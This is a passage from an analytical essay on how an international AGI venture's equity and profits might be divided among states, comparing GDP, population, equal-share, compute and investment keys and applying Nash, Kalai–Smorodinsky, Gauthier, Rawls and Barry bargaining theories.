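The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. Upstox, an Indian brokerage, lists the IMF's April figures for the six largest economies, from $32.38 trillion for the United States to $4.15 trillion for India. PPP calculations use American prices, so American output stays the same while the world total rises to $222.8 trillion, and the American share falls from about 26 percent to 15 percent. StatisticsTimes (2026) puts China's PPP output $11.7 trillion above America's, which gives China about 20 percent of the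 world total.

For computing power, the latest estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which uses customs records and China's own chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, updated on October 27, 2026, reports that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The shares for Japan, Germany and Britain come from an older, less complete count of AI supercomputers through July 2025, in the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025).

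The last column of the table shows a scenario in which shares are based on money paid in. Each country's contribution is the private investment in its AI companies from 2013 to 2024, as if the venture had taken over those companies and issued stock in return. The Federal Reserve's page gives this figure for nine countries, and the contribution of every other country is set at zero.

In the table, bold marks each country's best key and italics mark its worst. The sign ≈ marks a rough estimate rather than a published figure, and a dash means the sources give no separate number. Populations are rounded, with a world total of 8 billion.

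| Country | Market-rate GDP, 2026 | PPP GDP, 2026 | Population | Equal shares for states | AI compute, 2025–26 | Contribution scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.6% | 14.5% | 4.3% | *0.52%* | **72%** | 69.6% |
| China | 16.5% | **≈20%** | 17.5% | *0.52%* | 10% | 17.6% |
| India | 3.3% | ≈8% | **17.5%** | *0.52%* | – | 1.7% |
| Japan | **3.5%** | ≈3.1% | 1.5% | *0.52%* | 1.1% | 0.9% |
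| Germany | **4.3%** | ≈2.8% | 1.1% | *0.52%* | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | ≈2.1% | 0.9% | 0.52% | *0.5%* | **4.2%** |
| Netherlands | **≈1.1%** | ≈0.7% | 0.2% | 0.52% | – | *0%* |
| Brazil | ≈2.0% | ≈2.3% | **2.6%** | 0.52% | – | *0%* |
| Nigeria | ≈0.3% | ≈1.0% | **3.0%** | 0.52% | – | *0%* |
| Tuvalu | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | **0.52%** | *0%* | *0%* |
| Everyone else | ≈40% | ≈45% | 51% | 94.8% | ≈15%, including the dashes | 4.1% |

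Each of the six keys is best for at least one of the ten countries. The United States does best under computing power, China under PPP GDP, Britain under past investment and Tuvalu under equal shares. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands do best under market-rate GDP, and India, Brazil and Nigeria do best under population.

The worst key for each country is less certain. Equal shares are clearly the worst for the United States, China, Japan and Germany. India may get even less by computing power than from equal shares, since Epoch AI put Japan fifth in May 2025 with 1.4 percent and did not list India. Britain gets almost the same from either key. The zeros for the Netherlands, Brazil and Nigeria come from the scenario's assumption. Without it, the Netherlands would probably do worst by population, and Brazil and Nigeria by computing power. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*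 (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Africa and South America have almost no computing hubs suited to advanced AI.

The United States has the most at stake. If the key changed from computing power to population, its share would fall by 68 percentage points, or $680 billion of a $1,000 billion profit. India would gain about $142 billion if the key changed from market-rate GDP to population. China receives between 10 and 20 percent under every key except equal shares, so it has less reason than the United States or India to fight over the choice.

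The same comparisons can be made for countries missing from the table. A population key gives a country a larger share than a GDP key if its income per person is below the world average, which is about $15,800 at market rates and $27,800 at PPP. China, at about $14,900 and $31,000, would get more from population than from market-rate GDP, but more still from PPP GDP. A small rise in the yuan would put market-rate GDP ahead of population. Equal shares give more than market-rate GDP to any country with an economy smaller than $654 billion, which is 1/193 of world output. Nigeria's economy is well below that size and the Netherlands' is well above it.

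Small changes in the data can also reorder countries. Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026* shows India fourth in the IMF's October 2025 projections for 2026, but the April forecast put it sixth, behind Japan and Britain. The three countries' shares now differ by only about 0.2 percentage points, though that would still be worth about $2 billion a year from a profit of $1,000 billion.

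Shares in the contribution scenario depend on which country the founders credit with each investment. The figures used here assign an investment to the country where the AI company is, not the country the money came from. If a Japanese fund had put $20 billion into American AI companies, the scenario would count that money as American. Crediting it to Japan would raise Japan's share from 0.9 to 3.8 percent and lower the American share from 69.6 to 66.6 percent. The shares could also be very different if the venture raised new money. In Forethought's plan, for example, the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity.

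### Two readings of the capability key

The computing column applies to a venture in which every state gives up its own frontier programme. But under most plans the United States would host the venture, and a host might not give anything up.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for everyone else. If all states merge their programmes into a venture that none of them controls, a key based on surrendered capability gives them these same percentages as shares of ownership.

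Now suppose the United States hosts the venture and keeps the data centres on its territory, while only the other states stop. They would divide a pool of shares set aside for renouncing states, and the American 75 percent would drop out of the calculation. China would receive 15/25 of the pool, or 60 percent, and the EU 5/25, or 20 percent.

The founders would have to decide the pool's size separately. If they reserved 10 percent of the equity, as Forethought would for countries in good standing, China would own 6 percent of the venture instead of 15. The United States would get nothing from the pool, though it could own much of the remaining 90 percent by investing. It would have a weak case for claiming 75 percent as compensation for its frontier programme while the venture ran that programme on American soil under American law.

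Removing the United States from the calculation makes errors in the other figures matter much more. The table compares four estimates, the first and third from the Federal Reserve's page and the second and fourth from Epoch AI.

| Estimate | United States | China | China's part of the pool if the US hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, July 2021 | 35% | 42% | 66% |
| Known AI supercomputers, May 2025 | 74.5% | 14.1% | 55% |
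| Known AI supercomputers, July 2025 | 64% | 21% | 57% |
| Computing power since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 36% |

The two estimates from 2025 use the same database, so their gap of about ten percentage points in the American share probably reflects how analysts selected and counted the machines. Epoch AI warns that its database covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and that a country's true share could easily differ by five points or more. An error that size barely matters for an American share of 75 percent. But if the renouncing states together hold 25 percent and China's true share is between 10 and 20 percent, China should receive anywhere from 40 to 80 percent of the pool.

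The cut-off date also matters. In July 2021 China had more known AI supercomputing capacity than the United States. A treaty using that date would give China 42 percent if everyone gave up their programmes, twice its share under the July 2025 count. China would have a good argument for the earlier date, because later American export controls limited what it could buy. The United States could reply that the key should measure what China is giving up now, regardless of why it has so little.

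China's figure is also uncertain because of smuggling. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle estimate is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The October 2025 count that Abecassis and colleagues used gives China only 231,000, because it covers only known clusters. To get full credit under a capability key, China would have to declare its smuggled chips to the United States, whose export rules it had evaded.

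A count by owner would give different results from a count by location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of their machines are abroad. Norway, with 1.8 percent of known capacity in May 2025, ranked ahead of Japan, and the United Arab Emirates is building a huge campus with American companies. A host country that signs the treaty gives up the right to let anyone train frontier models on its territory, but the foreign owner loses the use of the chips. The founders would have to avoid compensating both for the same machines.

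Chips also measure what a country can do today better than what it could do in a few years. China had 3,218 gigawatts of electricity-generating capacity in 2024, against 1,294 in the United States and 1,126 in the EU. A key that measured potential by generating capacity would give China about two and a half times as much as the United States. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so China would have trouble using all that electricity for AI without imported chips.

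### What each citizen would receive

The next table shows what each national share would pay per person from an annual profit of $1,000 billion, rounded to about two significant figures. It leaves out the population key, which would pay everyone $125.

| Country | People | Market-rate GDP | PPP GDP | Equal shares for states | AI compute | Contribution scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $750 | $430 | $15 | $2,100 | $2,000 |
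| China | 1.4 billion | $120 | $140 | $3.70 | $71 | $130 |
| India | 1.4 billion | $24 | $57 | $3.70 | – | $12 |
| Japan | 120 million | $290 | $260 | $43 | $92 | $75 |
| Germany | 84 million | $510 | $330 | $62 | $180 | $240 |
| United Kingdom | 70 million | $490 | $300 | $74 | $71 | $600 |
| Netherlands | 18 million | $610 | $390 | $290 | – | $0 |
| Brazil | 210 million | $95 | $110 | $25 | – | $0 |
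| Nigeria | 240 million | $13 | $42 | $22 | – | $0 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $50 | $30 | $518,000 | $0 | $0 |

National totals can be misleading because populations differ. India and Japan would get about the same share of the venture by market-rate GDP, but each Japanese citizen would receive twelve times as much as each Indian. By computing power, China would get 10 percent and Germany 1.5 percent, but China's share would be worth less than half as much per person.

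The United States and China dominate most of the national totals, but their amounts per person differ greatly. Under four of the five keys in the table, an American would receive far more than the $125 that a population key would give, while a Chinese citizen would receive between $71 and $140. China's claims under those four keys are therefore close to what it would receive under a population key.

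### Gini coefficients by key

The Gini coefficients below compare people rather than states. Let *pᵢ* be country *i*'s share of world population and *sᵢ* its share of the venture, both written as fractions. If every country divides its money equally among its citizens, then

*G = sum of |sᵢpⱼ − sⱼpᵢ| over all pairs of countries*

For each pair of countries, we multiply each country's share of the venture by the other's share of the population and take the difference between the two products. The difference is zero when both countries receive the same amount per person. The invented countries Alta, Boria and Cassia have 5, 20 and 75 percent of the people, and receive 50, 40 and 10 percent of the venture when it is divided by national income. Alta and Boria contribute 0.08, Alta and Cassia 0.37, and Boria and Cassia 0.28, which add up to the 0.73 found earlier.

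| Key | Approximate Gini coefficient across people |
|---|---|
| Population | 0 |
| PPP GDP | 0.4 |
| Market-rate GDP | 0.6 |
| Equal shares for states | 0.80 |
| AI compute | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Contribution scenario | 0.88 |

The two GDP figures require an assumption about the 183 countries missing from the table. I put them into three groups: about 460 million people in other rich countries, 1.65 billion in middle-income countries and 2 billion in poor ones. These groups produce roughly 20, 15.5 and 4.5 percent of world output at market rates, and 16, 23 and 6.5 percent at PPP. Grouping leaves out the differences within each group, so the true coefficients should be slightly higher.

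The coefficient for computing power is a range because some national figures are missing. About 15 percent of computing power is outside the United States, China, Japan, Germany and Britain. The coefficient is 0.75 if this share is spread evenly over everyone else in the world, and 0.90 if it all belongs to other rich countries. The true value is probably nearer 0.90. An Oxford analysis cited by the ITU found that only 32 countries have data centres suited to advanced AI and more than 150 have none.

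Giving every state an equal share would divide the venture less equally among people than dividing it by market-rate GDP, because India and China have more than a third of the world's people but would together receive only 1 percent. A government should therefore not support equal state shares as a way to reduce inequality between people.

The contribution scenario is roughly as unequal as worldwide stock ownership, for which Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, even though the scenario assumes that every American has an equal stake. In practice, much of the stock issued for past investment would go to the investors themselves. If the richest tenth of Americans held nearly all of the American 70 percent, the coefficient would be well above 0.9. Assuming equal division within countries is less misleading for a population key, provided that governments or a trust pay the money out.

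A low coefficient also does not show that a key helps the poor. The coefficient rises with any departure from equal payments per person, even one that favors poorer people. The population key scores 0, but a key weighted by need would score higher because it would pay Nigerians more than Germans. For founders who care about need, the effect on total incomes is a better measure.

### Whether parties favour the rules that suit them

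If governments follow their interests, the first table predicts what they will say in negotiations. American delegates will talk about capability and investment, Nigerian ones about human equality and Tuvaluan ones about sovereignty. Research on climate negotiations, which involve a similar choice between keys, offers some support for this prediction.

In *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (2010), Andreas Lange and colleagues asked people involved in climate policy around the world which equity rules they thought various countries and regions supported. The rules resemble the keys for an AI venture. One gives everyone an equal right to emit, like a population key, and another bases rights on existing emissions, a form of grandfathering. Others charge countries according to their ability to pay or the pollution they cause. Lange's group then ranked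 the rules by how much each would cost a region. This ranking helped explain the answers, as regions seemed to support the rules that cost them less.

The survey recorded which rules people believed a region supported, so its results are evidence about reputations as much as motives. A cynical respondent might have guessed the answer from the region's interests. Respondents also saw reasons besides greed for using equity arguments, such as making an agreement easier to reach or responding to pressure from interest groups.

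In *A Fair Share* (2013), Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues ran a choice experiment in which ordinary people in the United States and China chose between four rules for dividing the cost of cutting carbon dioxide emissions. The rules were based on past emissions, current emissions, income and an equal right to emit per person. Each group favoured the rule that would cost its own country least, which was current emissions for the Americans and past emissions for the Chinese.

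These rules suited the two countries because of how much each had emitted and when. The United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution but produces only about an eighth of today's emissions. China has produced about a seventh of the historical total and nearly a third of today's. If the world had to share a bill of $100 billion, the United States would pay about $25 billion and China about $14 billion under a rule based on past emissions. Under a rule based on current emissions, the United States would pay about $13 billion and China about $32 billion.

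The experiment avoids the problem of second-hand opinions, but its choices were hypothetical and its respondents were citizens rather than negotiators. With only two countries, it is also hard to separate self-interest from the influence of arguments people have heard. Chinese officials have long argued that rich countries should pay for their past emissions, so many Chinese respondents may have known that argument best and sincerely found it convincing, rather than choosing the rule because it benefits them.

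Governments at the Washington naval conference and the founding of the New Development Bank also favoured measures that suited them. But China accepted an equal share in the bank after asking for more, so we can't always predict what a government will refuse from the rule it prefers.

A key isn't unfair just because a country gains from it. Each of the six keys is the best one for at least one country, so rejecting every key with a self-interested supporter would leave none. Nigeria would gain from a population key, which is a reason to be careful about taking a Nigerian minister's word that the key is fair. But the argument that people matter equally is no better or worse when the minister makes it than when anyone else does.

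Self-interest does weaken one kind of evidence that a rule is fair, the number of governments that support it. If most governments favour equal state shares because their countries are small, their agreement is weak evidence. Support from a country that would lose under the rule is stronger evidence. A Dutch government that argued for a population key would be asking for 0.2 percent of the venture instead of 1.1 percent, so it would presumably have some reason other than money.

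Negotiators can also test whether a government would keep to its reasoning if the numbers changed. They could ask an American delegate who defends shares by computing power to apply the same key to July 2021, when China led the count of known AI supercomputers. If the delegate says that capability should matter only at a date when the United States is ahead, he or she will have to give the others a better reason for choosing that date. If India wants 17.5 percent of the profit because all people count equally, it should explain why it would pay only 3.3 percent of the bill under the cost key. It could cite ability to pay. The United States would have to explain why it should receive 72 percent of the profit if it proposed to pay 22 percent of the costs, as it does at the UN.

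## Whether bargaining power can make a division fair

An American delegate with no other principle left to invoke might argue that the United States could develop advanced AI alone, so the other states should accept any share that leaves them better off than no deal would. Some philosophers hold roughly this view of fairness between independent parties.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry compared two traditions. Under justice as mutual advantage, terms are fair if self-interested parties would accept them, given what each could get without a deal. Under impartial justice, terms are fair if they are acceptable from a standpoint that ignores bargaining power. Barry preferred impartial justice. As Weale (2010) explains in *Brian Michael Barry*, he objected that under mutual advantage, any inequality that exists before the talks carries over into the agreement.

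### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash published the best-known formula for bargaining in 1950. Let *x₁* and *x₂* be what two parties receive from a deal, and let *d₁* and *d₂* be their no-agreement outcomes. The Nash solution is the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

*(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)*

Suppose Alta and Cassia can make $100 billion together, while alone they would make $30 billion and $10 billion, and each values every dollar equally. If they split the $100 billion 60–40, each gains $30 billion over what it would make alone, and the product of their gains (in billions) is 900. The product is only 800 at 50–50 and 875 at 65–35. Under these assumptions, the split with the highest product gives each party what it would make alone plus half of the extra $60 billion that the deal creates.

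Now suppose Alta finds a way to make $50 billion alone. The deal then creates only $40 billion more than the two could make separately, so Alta gets $70 billion and Cassia gets $30 billion. Cassia gets $10 billion less than before, although it contributes as much and the venture is just as profitable.

Nash proved that only his formula meets four conditions. The division must leave no possible gain unused, and it must give the same to parties in identical positions. It must not change when someone's satisfaction is measured in different units, or when an option that the parties would not have chosen anyway is removed. None of these conditions favours the strong. A party's power affects the division through what that party would get without an agreement, which the formula takes as given, however the party came by it.

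### Why the formula rewards spending on threats

In this example Alta's part of the $100 billion is

*x₁ = (100 + d₁ − d₂) / 2*

Alta therefore gains 50 cents for every dollar it adds to its own no-agreement outcome, and would pay up to $10 billion to raise that outcome by $20 billion. Suppose either state can raise its own outcome by that much for $6 billion. The table shows what each state has left after paying, in billions of dollars.

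| | Alta | Cassia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither spends | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Only Alta spends | 64 | 30 | 94 |
| Only Cassia spends | 50 | 44 | 94 |
| Both spend | 54 | 34 | 88 |

Each state does better by spending to improve its outcome if there is no agreement, whatever the other does. But if both spend, they divide the venture in the same proportions as before and have wasted $12 billion. An AI venture could lose much more, because the obvious way for a state to improve its no-agreement outcome is to build a rival frontier programme, which the venture is supposed to prevent. Paying states for the capability they give up creates a similar incentive.

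Alta also gains 50 cents for every dollar it could make Cassia lose if the talks failed. A cyberweapon that would cut Cassia's no-agreement outcome from $10 billion to −$10 billion raises Alta's part to $70 billion, as much as adding $20 billion to Alta's own no-agreement outcome would. A threat can raise Alta's part even if carrying it out would cost Alta money. If an embargo would cost Alta $10 billion and Cassia $30 billion, their no-agreement outcomes become $20 billion and −$20 billion, and Alta again gets $70 billion, provided Cassia believes the threat.

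Forethought's plan lists ways other countries could put pressure on the United States. They could bar their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or sell chip-making equipment to China instead. Some could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The plan's author, William MacAskill, thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the countries would be asking for fairly little. He also suggests that they form a coalition before approaching the United States, since together they would have more bargaining power. The Nash formula would give the same division whether countries formed a coalition or threatened a missile strike, if both changed the no-agreement outcomes by the same amount.

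### How the formula treats need

So far both states have valued every dollar equally. Suppose now that Alta still does, because it is rich, but Cassia is poor and values each extra dollar less than the one before. Suppose also that neither would get anything without a deal. Cassia's utility, the good it gets from the money, is the square root of the amount in billions, so its first billion adds 1 unit of utility and its hundredth adds only about 0.05.

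The Nash solution now maximizes *x* × √(100 − *x*), where *x* is Alta's part in billions of dollars. Alta gets about $67 billion and Cassia about $33 billion, so Cassia gets less because it is needy. If $10 billion moves from Cassia to Alta after an equal split, Alta's utility rises by 20 percent and Cassia's falls by only about 11 percent, so the product of their utilities goes up.

The split of 67 and 33 is plausible as a prediction. Cassia badly wants its first few billion and cares much less about later ones, so it will take a modest offer rather than risk getting nothing. But someone who thinks need matters would see Cassia's poverty as a reason to give it more. They would compare how much good a dollar does in each country. The Nash formula rules out that comparison, since multiplying all of Cassia's utilities by 1,000 still gives 67 and 33.

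The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. Each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other received only its no-agreement outcome. In this example, each state could get at most $100 billion, which would be worth 10 units of utility to Cassia. If Alta gets about $62 billion and Cassia about $38 billion, both receive about 62 percent of their maximum utility, since the square root of 38.2 is 6.18.

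Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Cassia does somewhat better than under Nash but still gets less than half. The solution also still rewards threats. When both states value every dollar equally, it gives Alta 60 and Cassia 40 in the original example, and 70 and 30 after Alta improves its position.

The two solutions differ most when something limits the most that one side could get. Suppose both states value dollars equally and would get nothing alone, but a law in Alta bars any foreign state from owning more than half of the venture. The Nash solution is still 50 and 50, because the law only forbids divisions that the parties would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule divides the venture in proportion to the most each state could get, which is 100 for Alta and 50 for Cassia, so they settle at 67 and 33. Under this rule, a host country could enlarge its own share by passing an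 ownership cap that no foreign state was going to exceed.

### Gauthier's limit on gains from harming others

David Gauthier gave mutual advantage its most developed defence in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people who care only about their own interests still have reason to accept moral limits. Cooperation makes everyone better off, but each person is tempted to cheat, so each does better by being someone others can trust. Morality then consists of whatever such people would agree to.

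According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier expected bargainers to look at how much each gives up compared with the best result it could have hoped for. In the original example, Alta could hope for 90, everything except Cassia's 10, and Cassia could hope for 70. At 60 and 40, each gives up 30 of the 60 it could have gained. Any other division would make one of them give up more than half. Between two parties, this rule gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing the problem as a bargain, but he kept a similar rule, which makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible.

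Unlike Nash, Gauthier limited which no-agreement outcomes could serve as a starting point. He adapted a condition from John Locke, under which nobody may better their own position by worsening someone else's. He argued, largely on practical grounds, that a party coerced into bad terms will break them when it can, so a lasting agreement has to start from positions reached without coercion.

Gauthier's limit separates threats that the Nash formula treats alike. The Netherlands may bargain by refusing to sell chip-making machines to the United States, because the refusal leaves Americans no worse off than if the Netherlands did not exist. A cyberattack would leave them worse off, so the threat of one must not count. The limit therefore brings Alta's 70 back to 60 if the 70 depends on a cyberweapon, but not if it depends on a better data centre.

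A rival frontier programme is harder to classify, because it can bring a state legitimate profits while endangering everyone else. Suppose Alta's programme adds $20 billion to what it could make alone and imposes a risk on Cassia equivalent to a loss of $15 billion. The no-agreement outcomes are then $50 billion for Alta and −$5 billion for Cassia, and Alta gets $77.5 billion of the $100 billion. If Alta must first compensate Cassia for the risk, the no-agreement outcomes become $35 billion and $10 billion, and Alta gets $62.5 billion. Most of the bargaining strength that Alta appeared to gain from its programme therefore came from the danger to Cassia, although nobody could put a reliable price on such a risk.

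The limit also depends on what would have happened without the other party, which is often unclear. The United States does not worsen China's position, in Gauthier's sense, by keeping American chips at home, but it arguably does by pressing the Netherlands not to sell chipmaking machines to China. Yet those machines contain American technology, so they might not exist without the United States.

### Rawls on threat advantage

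John Rawls thought no adjustment of this kind goes far enough. He criticized a 1955 lecture by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite about two neighbours, Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano, who can hear each other practise. Both would like to play undisturbed, but if they cannot agree, Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither did, whereas Luke would prefer silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear from a failure to agree, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

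In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), Rawls changed the example so that Matthew plays drums and Luke plays violin sonatas. If Matthew does not care whether Luke plays, the same method lets Matthew drum as often as he likes. Rawls concluded that "something has gone wrong". He did not dispute game theory as mathematics or as an account of how selfish people behave, but he denied that it could define fairness if it started from whatever preferences and positions people happened to have.

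In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Principles of justice must rank competing claims, but producing a ranking is not enough, since trial by combat does that too. People adopt such principles to avoid settling matters by force and cunning, and dividing by threat advantage brings these back. Rawls cites the economist Amartya Sen for a similar ethical objection to the Nash solution.

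In Rawls's thought experiment, people behind a "veil of ignorance" do not know their place in society, so they lack the information they need to bargain. They could still threaten to hold out for better terms, but they would not know which terms were better for them.

Mutual benefit still matters to Rawls, but he measures it from an equal division rather than from people's present positions. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls later adopted this benchmark because gains measured from existing holdings carry forward past injustice and luck. An unequal division can then be fair if even the worse-off party is better off than under equality. Suppose Alta and Cassia would make $100 billion from a venture with equal shares, but $150 billion if Alta held 60 percent and so had more reason to commit its best engineers. Alta would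 then get $90 billion and Cassia $60 billion, instead of $50 billion each. Rawls would not apply this reasoning globally, but founders could still use the same test.

### Barry's test of reasonable rejection

Barry agreed with Rawls that threats cannot make a division fair, but gave up the veil of ignorance in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, explains that Barry's parties know exactly who they are, because Barry thought a real agreement needed people who knew their own interests. They also want terms that others with the same wish could accept, and any of them may veto terms they could reasonably reject. So 5 percent of them can block a plan that benefits the other 95 percent at their expense.

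The test is about reasons for refusing, so it does not matter whether a party would actually sign. Pelligra's *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail* gives the example of an indebted country that accepts harsh terms from a lender. Both sides gain compared with a default, but a default would hurt the country far more. The country signs because it has no better option, so the terms can still be unjust. A country that joined an AI venture because it would otherwise lose all AI-related trade would be in much the same position.

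Weale finds three grounds for a veto in Barry's examples. Parties could reject terms that left them in absolute deprivation, terms that left them too far behind others, and terms that stopped governments from taxing people to pay for public goods. Cassia could use the first two against a venture that ruined its export industries and paid it nothing. It is less clear whether Cassia could reject 20 percent of the profit and insist on 30. Cross reports a related criticism by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who thinks Barry's test amounts to telling people to follow the rules best supported by moral reasons.

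Impartial justice is therefore compatible with more than one way of dividing ownership. Equal shares for states would give Alta and Cassia $50 billion each, while shares proportional to population would give Alta about $6 billion and Cassia $94 billion. Neither division changes when Alta raises its no-agreement outcome from 30 to 50. If everyone follows an impartial rule, a state gains nothing by strengthening its bargaining position before the talks.

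### The case for mutual advantage among states

That last claim is weak because it assumes that everyone follows the rule. Inside a country, courts and police can make a rich person pay a tax he considers unfair. No comparable authority can make the United States or China join a venture or stay in it. If the founders adopt the population key, Alta will get $6 billion from the venture when it could make $30 billion alone, so it will stay out and Cassia will be left with $10 billion. Cassia gets $40 billion under the Nash solution, so a rule that Alta rejects costs Cassia three-quarters of that amount.

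Terms that benefit each party can also last without an enforcer. *Strategic Justice*, a recent defence of this tradition, treats justice as a set of conventions that people have reason to follow as long as others do. The parties also don't need to share a moral theory. The United States and China are unlikely to agree on what people deserve, but each can tell whether an offer is better than no deal.

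Barry replied that self-interest supports an agreement only until someone can profit by breaking it. If Alta accepts 60 because it could get only 30 alone, it has no reason to stay once it can get 70 alone. According to Cross, Gauthier answered that people do best in the long run if others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Cross also cites Jonathan Wolff, who thinks the outcome depends on how many people cheat and how often.

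Gauthier's answer has some force for most treaties, because governments deal with one another for decades and a reputation for cheating hurts them. It is weaker for an AI venture, because a state that controlled far more capable AI than anyone else might no longer need other countries' trust. But that state might also break an impartial agreement unless it cared about fairness for its own sake, so this objection does more to show that the venture needs safeguards than to settle which terms are fair.

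### States with nothing to offer or threaten

Under mutual advantage, a party has a claim only if the others gain by including it or lose by leaving it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals from justice altogether, which some critics find unacceptable. The same is true of future generations, and Weale explains that Barry thought their case especially serious because people who do not yet exist cannot offer the living anything in return.

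Suppose Alta and Cassia can make $100 billion together and would make the same amount if Tuvalu joined. They have no selfish reason to give Tuvalu anything. If the treaty required Tuvalu's signature, the Nash formula would give Tuvalu a full share of the gains, but Alta and Cassia could avoid that by writing a treaty that did not require its signature.

Gauthier's limit on harm offers little protection, because it applies only to people with whom one has reason to cooperate. Even if it covered everyone, it would only forbid making them worse off than they would have been without any contact. If a poor country has built an export industry by selling services to rich ones, and AI replaces that industry, the country loses income it had only because of its contact with them, so by this standard nobody has wronged it.

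Following David Hume, Rawls held that questions of justice normally arise between people of roughly similar powers, none of whom can dominate the rest. In 1958 he allowed that the "persons" in his theory could be nations. But the United States and Tuvalu don't have roughly similar powers, and if AGI gave one country a decisive lead, even the great powers might not. When powers are that unequal, a theory that bases justice on mutual advantage gives weaker states no claim, though that is when they most need one.

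Thucydides' Melian debate, which Rawls mentions in a footnote, is an old example of bargaining between unequal powers. In 416 BC Athenian envoys told the small island of Melos that justice applied only between parties of equal strength, and demanded its submission. The Melians refused, and Athens besieged the island, killed its men and enslaved the women and children. Submitting would have been better for the Melians, so the Athenian offer was mutually advantageous compared with the threat. Gauthier would disqualify it because the threat was violent. His theory would provide much weaker grounds for objecting if the Athenians had instead found Melos useless and let it starve.

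A defender of division by bargaining power can answer that few states are completely powerless. Many small states could together close a large market to the venture, and voters in rich countries may care about poor people abroad. Either could win poor countries a share, but that share would depend on whether those countries managed to organise or those voters stayed generous. Dividing ownership by bargaining power would also give weak states a reason to become dangerous, as paying states to surrender chips would.

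### Feasible without being fair

Power limits which agreements are possible, but an agreement is not fair just because nothing better was available. MacAskill takes roughly this position in the Forethought plan. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States would not accept China's inclusion. He admits that the group is unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

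This is more candid than calling the plan fair, and it can be a good reason to sign. If Cassia must choose between a poor deal and no deal, its government would serve its people badly by holding out for a fair one. But claims about feasibility are easy to exaggerate. The table compares the Nash solution with the most equal division that would leave Alta no worse off than it would be without a deal, assuming Cassia could make $10 billion alone.

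| What Alta could make alone | Nash solution (Alta, Cassia) | Most equal division Alta can accept without loss |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| $50 billion | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |
| $70 billion | 80, 20 | 70, 30 |

In every row, the least Alta would accept is smaller than the share the Nash solution would give it. If Alta could make $30 billion alone, an equal split would still leave it $20 billion better off. If it could make $50 billion alone, it would gain nothing from an equal split, so the founders would have to offer it slightly more. Real governments sometimes accept an equal split, as China did in the New Development Bank.

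Alta might still refuse anything below 60, which would make an equal split infeasible, but only because Alta had decided to refuse it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated this kind of argument with a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, and that he will return the child only if the parents pay, so they should pay. A friend of the family can offer this argument as advice, but the kidnapper can't use it to justify his demand, because he is the one who makes the payment necessary. MacAskill can similarly advise other countries to accept an American majority because the United States would refuse anything less. An American official who gave the same reason would only be repeating the demand. He would need a different reason, such as the money his country was contributing or the risk it was taking.

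Each unfair term also needs its own feasibility argument. MacAskill prefers a small group of founders partly because it could reach agreement faster. That is a reason to have few negotiators, but not to give people outside the talks a small share, since paying them afterwards does not slow the talks down. Likewise, an American demand for control over decisions would be a reason to give the United States a majority of the votes, but not a majority of the profit.

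Scholars disagree about whether a theory of justice can accommodate both power and impartiality. Weale has argued that it can, while *Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* argues that the two are incompatible and supports Barry's position over Gauthier's. Negotiators do not have to settle this, because they can use an impartial standard to rank the possible agreements and use bargaining power only to predict which ones states will sign. In the table's first row, the choice between an equal split and the Nash solution makes a $10 billion difference to Cassia.

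Terms justified only by feasibility should end once fairer terms become feasible. MacAskill's draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That would give excluded countries a chance to press their complaint, but if the venture had made its leading member much stronger by then, fairer terms could be even less feasible than at the start. Countries that accept an unjust share for now therefore have good reason to ask for a date and method of revision before they sign.

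## Formulas that combine several keys

Founders who cannot agree on one key can combine several in a hybrid formula. They might average two keys, guarantee every state a minimum, or divide different parts of the equity by different rules.

### Averages, floors, caps, pools and compression

The simplest hybrid is a weighted average. Let *a* be a state's share under one key, *b* its share under another, and *w* a weight between 0 and 1. The state's combined share is then

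*s = w × a + (1 − w) × b*

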